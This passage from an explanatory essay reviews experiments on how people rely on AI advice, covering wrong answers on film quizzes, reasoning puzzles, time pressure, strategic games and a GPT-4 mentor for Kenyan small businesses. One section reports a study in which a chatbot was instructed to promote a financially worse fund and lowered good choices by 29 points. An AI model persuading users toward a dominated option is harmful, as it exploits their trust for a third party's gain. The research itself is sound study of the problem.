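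Whether people act on advice is a poor guide to whether it helped them. The accountant might love her conversation with the chatbot, take the job it recommended and be no happier a month later. She might also find the conversation irritating, ignore the advice for two weeks and then have the talk with her partner that the chatbot suggested, which helps them both. Happiness isn't always the right test either. Someone who gives £50 to a malaria charity has less money to spend and may feel no different, but could still be right to think that giving was the better choice.

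Neither the trial nor the donation experiment directly measured how well people reasoned. Participants in the donation experiment asked the AI more questions about the charity and the ethics of the decision than they asked human advisers. Someone who learned what a mosquito net costs, thought about it and still gave £30 may have reasoned better without the donation showing it. In the trial, someone could have followed excellent advice without understanding why it suited them. Researchers could have gathered some evidence about reasoning by asking donors for the best argument against the amount they chose, and asking people in the trial what would have made them reject the advice.

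## Wrong answers, time pressure and the decision to stop thinking

Part of deliberating is deciding when to stop. The accountant can settle her question tonight, keep thinking until Friday, or tell the firm she needs another week. Most experiments on AI advice leave out the last option by requiring a rating, an amount or a choice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer and found that they almost never did once they had an AI to ask.

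### Six questions about films

The July 2026 paper reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". Only some could consult an AI. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, an LLM from StepFun, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered the same questions correctly, so the experiments show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often they will get it.

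In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with AI. The live model sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with AI declined 3%.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the experiment with 843 people, in which a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

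| Share of questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payments | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payments | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without AI, the payments led people to drop some of their wrong guesses. With AI, they helped a little more, because people consulted it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and gave more right answers, but people still got three-quarters of the questions wrong. On these figures, the average participant who faced the payments lost about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

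The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as summaries now do in search engines. Without payments, participants who saw it declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% for those who had no AI. With payments, the figures were 7% and 39%.

One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payments, average confidence was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. Across the experiments that recorded correctness, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people could use AI and had no money at stake. Some participants who would have answered correctly must therefore have given a wrong answer because of the AI.

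### Misplaced confidence or a lower threshold

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That goes too far, since participants had no obvious way of knowing how bad it was. Someone who thinks an answer has a probability *p* of being right expects to earn 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents by giving it, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. Participants who had both AI and payments reported an average confidence of 74. Someone who is 74% sure can expect to gain 4.8 cents and so should answer, which means the participants' mistake was overconfidence.

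Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer from an AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough and stop thinking. But the AI could instead have made people more confident without changing their threshold. Comparing equally confident people with and without AI would help to separate the two explanations. If those with AI still declined to answer less often, their threshold would have dropped. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet distinguished trust in the AI from other explanations. The difference matters in practice because teaching people where LLMs fail should correct misplaced confidence but might not raise a lowered threshold.

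They also contrast their results with the older finding that people move only about a third of the way towards advice. That finding comes mostly from tasks in which people first make their own estimate. Their participants often had no firm view on the colour of a cartoon turtle, so they had nothing to weigh against the advice.

### Cognitive surrender

Reasoning problems are different, because people can check the advice for themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In a similar problem, a coat and a scarf cost $110 together, and the coat costs $100 more than the scarf. Most people's first thought is that the scarf costs $10, but then the coat would cost $110 and the total would be $120. The correct answer is $5 for the scarf and $105 for the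 coat.

The three experiments used GPT-4o and had 1,372 participants in total. For each problem, hidden instructions made GPT-4o give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Participants could consult it or ignore it. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, two-thirds of them with access to the chatbot. Those participants opened it for about half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers overall than people without a chatbot (77% versus 65%), although half of the chatbot's advice was wrong.

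The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because the wrong advice was the answer many people would have given anyway. People without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure, and the table shows it for the first and third experiments.

| Share of problems solved | No chatbot | Chatbot with right advice | Chatbot with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
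| Third experiment, no bonuses | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonuses and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points in the first experiment. If that drop came entirely from the 53% of problems on which people opened the chat, the advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. That is less than 80, but still large for problems that people can check by adding two numbers.

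The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other half, and followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still accepted wrong advice more often than not. Their accuracy with wrong advice was 19 points lower than their accuracy alone, compared with a gap of 12 points in the other half, though this comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem alone. Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped.

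We can estimate from the same figures how often the AI must be right for people to do better with it than alone. If the AI is right in a share *r* of cases, average accuracy with the chatbot in the first experiment would be 31.5 + 39.5*r* per cent. This exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone if *r* is above 0.36. For people with bonuses and feedback, the AI has to be right more than 53% of the time, because they solve more problems without it. These rough calculations assume that people would use a better or worse AI in the same way, but they suggest that the same AI can improve the answers of people who aren't trying very hard and worsen the answers of people who are.

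### How surrender differs from sensible delegation

Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students learning maths, gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the student works out what to calculate. The accountant is offloading if she has a chatbot convert the new salary into take-home pay, but she has surrendered if she asks it whether to move and adopts the answer without further thought.

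People with little time may sensibly delegate more than arithmetic to AI. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Whether deferring is sensible depends on whether the person has a reason to defer in this case and would stop if that reason went away.

Suppose the chatbot works out what the accountant would owe in tax after the move. She thinks there is a 10% chance of an error that would cost her $2,000, and an hour of checking would find it. Checking is then worth $200 to her on average, which is probably a good use of an hour. If the chance of an error is 1%, checking is worth $20, and with three evenings left she might do better to talk to her partner. Nobody does this sum every time, but a sensible delegator will check more when an error is more likely, would cost more or is easier to spot. Someone who has surrendered will accept the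 answer in every case.

The participants in these experiments seem to have fallen somewhere in between. Money led them to consult the AI less in the film experiments, and money with feedback led them to reject more wrong advice in the reasoning problems. People who had given up thinking would not have responded this way. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, no bonus was at stake, so accepting the AI's answers without checking them could have been a reasonable way to save effort. It is harder to excuse the people who had money at stake, knew which of their answers had been wrong and still accepted wrong advice 58% of the time.

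Shaw and Nave infer people's thinking from their answers, so their method can't determine how much of this was surrender. When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 20% they rejected it and solved the problem, which counts as offloading, and in the remaining 7% they rejected it and still got the problem wrong. Under this method, someone who read the explanation carefully but made a mistake and agreed with it would count as having surrendered, and someone who ignored the AI and solved the problem unaided would count as having offloaded, although they had delegated nothing.

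### Thirty seconds per problem

Shaw and Nave expected people under time pressure to rely on the AI more. In their second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for all but one problem, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%.

People under time pressure opened the chat about as often as people without it (50% of problems versus 54%), and followed wrong advice about equally often (72% versus 75%). One likely reason they didn't use the chat more is that typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of the 30 seconds. The limit seems to have hurt people mainly by making it harder to find a better answer when they distrusted the advice. When people under time pressure consulted an AI that was wrong, they found the right answer in only 6% of cases, about 12 percentage points lower than without time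 pressure.

The chatbot's accuracy still made a large difference to hurried participants. Those who used it at least twice solved 71% of the problems when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. They had chosen to use it, and they trusted AI more than the others did, so the figures may not apply to everyone.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Earlier research on hurried decisions mostly used simpler systems than LLMs. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens. Participants had to combine each alien's list of symptoms with a set of rules to find the best of several medicines. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%.

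Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, some with timers on the screen and some without. The timers had no clear effect on overreliance. People who had worked with a timer kept up the pace after it was gone, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare. So in the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, either with timers for the whole session or with none.

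Whether people saw the advice before or after answering made little difference without timers, but it mattered more with them. Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice first, while those who answered first ended up at 44%. But people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 55, with about the same accuracy (0.74 versus 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). In 20 minutes, someone could treat about 29 aliens with advice first, scoring about 22 points, or 22 aliens with advice second, scoring about 17. More overreliance might be acceptable for a doctor with a full waiting room, but the accountant has only one decision to make and would gain little by saving 14 seconds.

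Whether AI advice should come before or after a person's own answer may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two groups by how much they overrelied on the AI, a tendency that stayed fairly stable through the session. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who overrelied more scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Those who overrelied less did equally well either way and were faster with advice first. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

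### Hotel reviews and tumour slides

Making people answer first does not always protect them from wrong AI advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People typically get about 55% of these right, little better than guessing. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

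Every participant worked under three sets of rules. In one, they earned 50 cents for each right answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the third, they got the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw highlighted words, and some read an explanation that ChatGPT had written to support the verdict. ChatGPT could also have written an explanation supporting the opposite verdict on the same review.

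Haduong and Smith expected the threat of losing money to make people more careful. Instead, participants who saw no explanation or a ChatGPT explanation became somewhat worse at sticking to a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. Time pressure did more harm, making people who read ChatGPT's explanations less likely both to take good advice and to reject bad advice. They seem to have rushed more than they needed to, using about 20 of the 30 seconds they had for each review.

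The threat of loss had a different effect here from the 10-cent penalty in the film experiments, perhaps because participants who distrusted the AI about a film could write "I don't know" and lose nothing. In the hotel task, participants' only alternative to the AI's verdict was a guess they had little faith in.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that experts under time pressure also rely more on AI. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The specialists first worked alone, then saw the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They worked against a timer on half of the images.

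The study tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and found signs of it. Specialists were more likely to accept the AI's estimate when it was close to their own earlier mistake. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more overall but weakened the link with their earlier opinion, contrary to what the researchers expected. The specialists seem to have accepted the AI's figure with less regard to whether it matched their own, which might improve estimates if the AI is accurate. The result is tentative because the study had only 28 participants.

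People in a hurry may stay close to the first answer they see or give, which would explain some of these findings. Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliance rose most when the AI's answer came first. They also cite an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, in which people who had already answered usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. The hotel review results fit this explanation less well, because hurried participants abandoned correct first answers more often. Perhaps people only stick with a first answer if they believe in it.

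### Ten minutes or thirty with GPT-4o

All of these tasks have short answers. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) studied a decision that took longer and had no single right answer. The 393 participants imagined they were on the council of a town whose water a company had polluted. The company had offered to deal with the pollution if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign leaflet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay defending their decision to accept or refuse the offer.

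Participants had either 30 minutes or 10, which earlier participants had found too short. Some could use a chatbot running GPT-4o during the first third of the session, some throughout, some during the last third and some not at all. The essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy those documents were, and lost points for invented content, repetition and writing errors. An LLM marked the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them.

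| Average essay score | Chatbot at the start | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot at the end | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

In a study by Zhi and colleagues, people who had 10 minutes did better on an essay if they had the chatbot from the start, while those who had 30 minutes did better if they began by themselves. There is good evidence that the effect of timing depended on how long people had (p < 0.001), but the evidence for differences within each time limit is weaker. With 10 minutes, the two groups who had the chatbot from the start clearly beat the group who got it at the end, but not the group without one. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores was statistically significant.

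The participants' behaviour suggests why extra time did so little for people who started with the chatbot. People who started alone came up with about two more arguments of their own when they had 30 minutes instead of 10. The extra time added almost none for those who started with the chatbot, even in the group that lost access to it after 10 minutes and had 20 more to think. People who had the chatbot throughout looked at 2.4 documents on average while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without one, and remembered less of the documents afterwards. Most used the chatbot to summarise documents or clear up details rather than to decide for them. This looks like textbook offloading, but it still seems to have narrowed what they went on to consider.

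With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end also gave less one-sided arguments than people who worked alone throughout, though about as many. One participant had written an essay against the offer, then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons and added that accepting would bring the town immediate financial relief. A more even split between the two sides is not always better, since the evidence may favour one of them. But people who got the chatbot late had already formed their own view, and consulting it at least brought up considerations they had missed.

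Participants rated their critical thinking about the same regardless of when they had used the chatbot, even though their essays differed. Self-assessments were also unreliable in several earlier experiments.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

The wrong answers in these experiments were accidental or set up by the researchers, but a company might also want its customers to choose wrongly. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, August 2026) tested this in an experiment. Participants decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value.

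This looks like a matter of taste or of guessing the market, but it isn't. If someone invests *x* in each period, with a purchase fee *β* and a final fee *α*, then

final value = (*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × growth of the index

Both providers share the last term, so only the first two matter. Suppose provider A charges $2 per purchase and 10% at the end, and provider B charges $10 per purchase and 2% at the end. For someone who invests $60 each time, A leaves 58 × 0.90 = $52.20 per instalment before growth and B leaves 50 × 0.98 = $49, so A is better whatever the market does. For someone who invests $200, A leaves $178.20 and B leaves $186.20, so B is better. The two are equal at $100. For any other amount, one provider is strictly worse, or "dominated", and nobody has a financial reason to pick it, however they feel about risk.

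The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, and the researchers told it to promote a randomly chosen provider. When it promoted the better one, the share of people who chose well was 23.6 percentage points higher than with no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share was 29.3 points lower. If a chatbot promoted each provider half the time, people would therefore do slightly worse on average than with no advice.

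Telling some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference to its influence. Warnings also did not protect people from biased writing assistants. Human advisers who earned a commission swayed people too, but less than the bank's chatbot did. When promoting the better provider, the chatbot raised good choices by 9.9 points more than the human advisers did, and when promoting the worse one, it lowered them by 13.6 points more. People who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but did not match it.

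Greubel and colleagues suggest that the AI argued better. It used similar arguments to the human advisers, but its conversations scored higher for persuasiveness, and those scores accounted for a good part of the gap. However, GPT-5 mini produced the scores, so it was rating its own writing.

An adviser arguing against the facts moved people about as far as one arguing for them, even though the facts completely favoured one side and participants could in principle have worked out the answer with a calculator. This casts doubt on whether people can tell good advice from bad by listening to the reasons.

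### From right answers to values

The error rates in these experiments don't apply to choices about values, because measuring them requires questions with right answers. No formula shows that one of the accountant's options would leave her better off whatever happens. If a chatbot persuades her to take the job, nobody can count her decision as an error like those behind the 80% and 29.3-point figures.

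The findings about timing are more likely to carry over. Zhi and colleagues graded people's reasons rather than their decisions, and a difficult personal choice also involves finding and weighing considerations. They also held the total time constant, unlike Rahman and colleagues in their study of values. But the councillors were deciding for an imaginary town from a fixed set of documents. The accountant's most important evidence is in her memory and in conversations with her partner, and a chatbot can't summarise it unless she has put it into words.

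This is one reason to expect people to defer less to AI on their own affairs. Participants in the film experiments often knew nothing they could weigh against the AI's answer, whereas the accountant knows how lonely she was after her last move. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, where people knew their own preferences about giving, advice from ChatGPT had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

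There are also reasons to expect the opposite. People can't check a claim that they would regret staying the way they can check a sum about a coat and a scarf. In the studies pooled by Bailey and colleagues, people also gave more weight to advice on subjective estimates. And "I don't know yet" is often the right response to a question about what one wants, so losing the habit of saying it would do more harm there than in a film quiz. No experiment described here tested this. Researchers could give people real decisions with the option of waiting a week, and see whether those who had talked to a chatbot waited less often.

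The remedies may be the hardest part to transfer to decisions about values. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when each right answer earned money and they got immediate feedback. Such decisions rarely offer either. If the accountant takes the wrong job, she may need a year to find out, and she will have no way to compare that year with the one she would have had at home.

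## Advice on strategy in games and small businesses

If the accountant asks her firm for a one-year trial, her manager might see the request as sensible caution or as a lack of commitment. A chatbot could reason correctly about what an ideally rational manager would do and still give her bad advice, because her own manager may not think that way. Economists study this problem with a guessing game called the beauty contest.

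### Guessing what other people will guess

Each player in a beauty contest game picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction, often two-thirds, of the average. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared picking shares to a newspaper competition in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would find prettiest.

Level-k reasoning is a model in which each player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do. Level-0 players pick without considering anyone else, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent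 Hypergames* (2025) gives the general formula, in which *p* is the fraction:

guess at level k = 50 × p^k

With more steps, the guesses shrink towards 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's equilibrium, because nobody can then do better by switching to another number.

Most people stop reasoning well before they reach 0. Suppose the average guess is 30, so the target, two-thirds of the average, is 20. A guess of 22.2, which takes two steps of reasoning, misses by 2.2, while a guess of 0 misses by 20. A player who was advised to guess 0 would lose to someone who had reasoned two steps, even though the advice was correct in theory. Good advice has to fit how the other players actually reason, which an adviser can't learn from the rules of the game.

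### An adviser built on level-k theory

In *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning*, Di Cagno and Lin (2025) ran a four-stage beauty contest game. They used ChatGPT to build an adviser based on level-k theory and gave it to some of the players. They also studied how players with and without the adviser responded to each other.

To estimate how deeply people reasoned, the researchers extended the cognitive hierarchy model, which resembles level-k reasoning except that players expect a mixture of less sophisticated opponents. For example, a level-2 player who thinks that half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average guess of about 41.7, and so guesses 27.8 instead of 22.2, as in level-k reasoning.

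Di Cagno and Lin report that people who played against AI-guided opponents overestimated what the AI could do, which led them to reason at higher levels themselves. They attribute this to more sophisticated backward induction, which means working back from the end of a chain of reasoning to the choice at hand. They also report that AI guidance improved reasoning among the people who received it, but the effect varied with their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of problems with tempting wrong answers that Shaw and Nave adapted.

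The guesses alone can't show whether the advised players learned to reason or copied the adviser. Someone who works out 14.8 and someone who enters 14.8 because ChatGPT suggested it both look like level-3 players. The variation by test score is some evidence against pure copying, since players who all adopted the same recommendation would have made the same guess. But people with different scores may differ in how readily they copy, and many of Shaw and Nave's participants accepted an AI's answers with little checking.

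To test whether players had understood the method or only picked up that low numbers win, researchers could take the adviser away and change the fraction to four-thirds. A level-1 player would then guess 66.7 and a level-2 player 88.9, and further steps would lead to 100. Players who had only picked up that low numbers win would still guess low.

Higher-level reasoning also doesn't always produce better guesses, so people who overestimate AI may think harder and do worse. Suppose the target is two-thirds of the average guess, and a player guesses 8 because they expect AI-guided opponents to average 12. If the opponents actually average 27, the target is 18, and the player loses to anyone who guessed 15.

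### Playing against chatbots

People also expect a lot from LLMs when they play against them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played in groups of three for a £3 prize. They played first against other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both long since superseded.

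The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the LLMs, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the LLMs, six said that LLMs could reason their way to 0, and another four expected the LLMs to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize. The students best at strategic reasoning chose 0 more often than the rest, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = .066).

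In fact, both LLMs had chosen 50. A student who guessed 0 still won, because the target was 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. Students could win even if they were badly wrong about the LLMs, so winning would not have corrected their mistake.

Practice may explain part of the drop, because everyone played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several similar games before the one Barak and Costa-Gomes used for the comparison. In those sessions the average guess fell by only 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

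### How well LLMs judge human opponents

An adviser can make the same kind of mistake about people. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to play 16 versions of the beauty contest against groups from earlier experiments, such as first-year students or people at game theory conferences. Each model played each version 50 times. For four versions with about 18 players, the table gives the target the models should have aimed for, calculated from the guesses people made in the original experiments.

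| | Students, half the average | Students, two-thirds | First-year economics students, two-thirds | Game theory audiences, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Target | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
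| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

The models mostly guessed lower than people had. HSE University, where some of the researchers work, concludes that LLMs overestimate how rational their opponents are. Llama did, guessing 2.8 against ordinary students when the target was 24.5. But a good player should guess below the average, and GPT-4o's guess of 22.0 against the same students was close to the target. Against the game theorists, GPT-4o's guess of 20.5 was too high, so it underestimated how rational they were.

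GPT-4o mini's guesses also changed with the wording of the question. When the researchers rephrased the instructions using synonyms, its average guess in the second version rose from 22.2 to 33.5. That increase is about five times the difference between its guesses against first-year students and against game theorists. A user who phrases a question slightly differently could therefore get advice suited to quite different opponents.

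In the two-player version, the models also missed that 0 always wins or ties, whatever the opponent guesses, because the lower number is always closer to the target. Against first-year economics students, the models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. Most people missed it too. In the original two-player experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

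The researchers told the models to play as members of the group, with the same skills as their opponents, so the guesses may differ from the advice the models would give. Results for other models vary widely. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that LLMs reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below typical human players. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained to reason step by step could outperform people.

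Better reasoning should fix the two-player mistake, but in larger groups an adviser also needs to know about the other players. The accountant has most of that information herself. She may remember how her manager reacted when a colleague asked to work abroad for six months, and a chatbot can't take that into account unless she mentions it.

### When other people may be taking AI advice

Strategic advice becomes harder to judge when other people in the group have advisers too. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied this with a weakest-link game. Each of four players has 20 hours to divide between a private project and a joint one. The joint project pays according to the smallest contribution, so that

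coins earned = 20 − own hours on the joint project + 1.6 × fewest hours anyone puts into it

If all four put in 20 hours, each earns 32 coins. If all four put in nothing, each keeps 20 coins. If three put in 20 hours and the fourth puts in nothing, the three earn nothing and the fourth keeps 20 coins.

Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots for advice 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended putting in no hours 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended putting in all 20 hours 95 times. Either recommendation can be sensible, depending on what the other players will do. But if three players followed Gemini's usual advice and one followed ChatGPT's, the three would lose everything.

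Some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong for anyone who wanted to earn more. The researchers also asked it how many hours a player should put in for each possible minimum number of hours among the other players. In 53% of cases, ChatGPT recommended zero hours regardless of what the others did. A player who knows that the other three have each put in 20 hours would earn 32 coins by matching them and 20 by following this advice.

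The main experiment, in April 2026, was about people who could not use AI themselves. The researchers told 81 of them that nobody in their group could use it and 80 that some of the others might. Those told that others might use AI put fewer hours into the joint project (10.4 versus 12.6) and expected fewer from the others (9.4 versus 11.4). They also gave less in a second game, in which players could keep 20 tokens or add them to a shared pot that benefited everyone (7.4 tokens versus 9.5).

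The two groups faced the same payoffs, so the mere possibility that others had AI advice changed what people chose. In the weakest-link game, expecting little effort from others can be self-fulfilling, because it gives people a good reason to hold back. The result needs to be replicated because Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that people would put in more hours, thinking that AI advice would make it easier to see that everyone gains from full effort.

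### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

A business owner also has to predict what customers and competitors will do, but without knowing the rules or payoffs. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. The businesses included food stalls, farms, clothes shops and internet cafés, and made an average profit of about 19,600 shillings a month.

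The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive an AI mentor on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4. They instructed it to act as a business mentor to Kenyans with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical strategies. Owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The researchers warned the owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to adopt. The other 318 owners received links to business training guides.

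All the owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before the mentor became available and four afterwards. The researchers combined these figures into one measure of performance.

The latest version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports that the AI mentor had no detectable effect on average. Among owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half beforehand, those with the mentor did nearly 10% worse than those without it, while in the stronger half they did more than 15% better.

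The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, the loss among weaker businesses was statistically significant (p = .02), while the gain among stronger ones fell just short of significance (p = .09). The difference between the two halves was also significant (p = .02), so the mentor probably affected them differently.

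The comparison may understate the effects of AI, because the control group could still use other chatbots. According to the paper's appendix, 38% of that group already used ChatGPT at least once a week. However, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, contradicts this figure by stating that 80% of participants had never used a generative AI tool.

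### Why stronger and weaker businesses diverged

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published paper reports no important difference between weaker and stronger owners in the questions they asked or the answers they received. Among owners who used the mentor, the typical weaker owner sent nine messages and the typical stronger owner eight, and both received about 15 suggestions. The researchers now think the two groups differed in which suggestions they carried out.

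The evidence comes from the owners' descriptions of changes they had made. These descriptions tended to include words from the mentor's answers, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owner's question, so the advice seems to have influenced what owners did. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the mentor raised this by 12 percentage points. Access had no clear effect among stronger owners.

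Stronger owners who had the mentor described more unusual changes. One internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner introduced a popular new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. The researchers conclude that these owners had the judgement to pick ideas that suited their business, while weaker owners acted on generic suggestions that raised their costs or cut their profit on each sale.

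A discount could backfire if competitors match it. Suppose a stall buys drinks for 40 shillings each and sells 100 a day for 50, making 1,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 45, the stall has to sell 200 drinks to make as much. It might do that by drawing customers from the stall next door. But if the neighbour cuts prices too, each stall might sell 110 drinks and make only 550 shillings. As in the beauty contest, good advice depends on accurately predicting what other people will do.

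However, discounts and advertising may not be what hurt the weaker businesses. In the control group, 55% of stronger owners mentioned them, slightly more than the 53% of weaker owners with the mentor. Perhaps the same tactics work for a business with loyal customers and healthy profits but not for one without them. The figures also group free social media posts with price cuts, which cost a business much more.

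The trial randomised who had the mentor but not which advice people followed, so it can't show that poor choices caused the losses. Stronger owners may have had better judgement, or they may have had the money to stock a new detergent and enough passing trade to sell it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give owners in both halves a small grant along with the mentor. If the weaker owners still lost money, judgement would be the more likely cause. Researchers could instead ask experienced local traders to rate the suggestions each owner had adopted, without telling them which owners were stronger.

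David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to make good use of AI advice, and that human coaches might help provide it. The AI mentor cost only a few dollars per owner, which leaves room in the budget for some human help. But a coach would do less for an owner who had chosen good advice but couldn't afford to follow it.

These results also complicate the idea that AI advice helps most where people know least. On problems with a right answer, a struggling person can benefit by copying a good AI's answer. But the Kenyan owners received several suggestions at a time, and choosing between them required some of the knowledge they had hoped to get from the mentor. Newer models may offer better suggestions than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they would still need information about each business from its owner. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in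 Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Kampala of an LLM designed to help entrepreneurs understand their customers and market.

### Executives and the price of Nvidia shares

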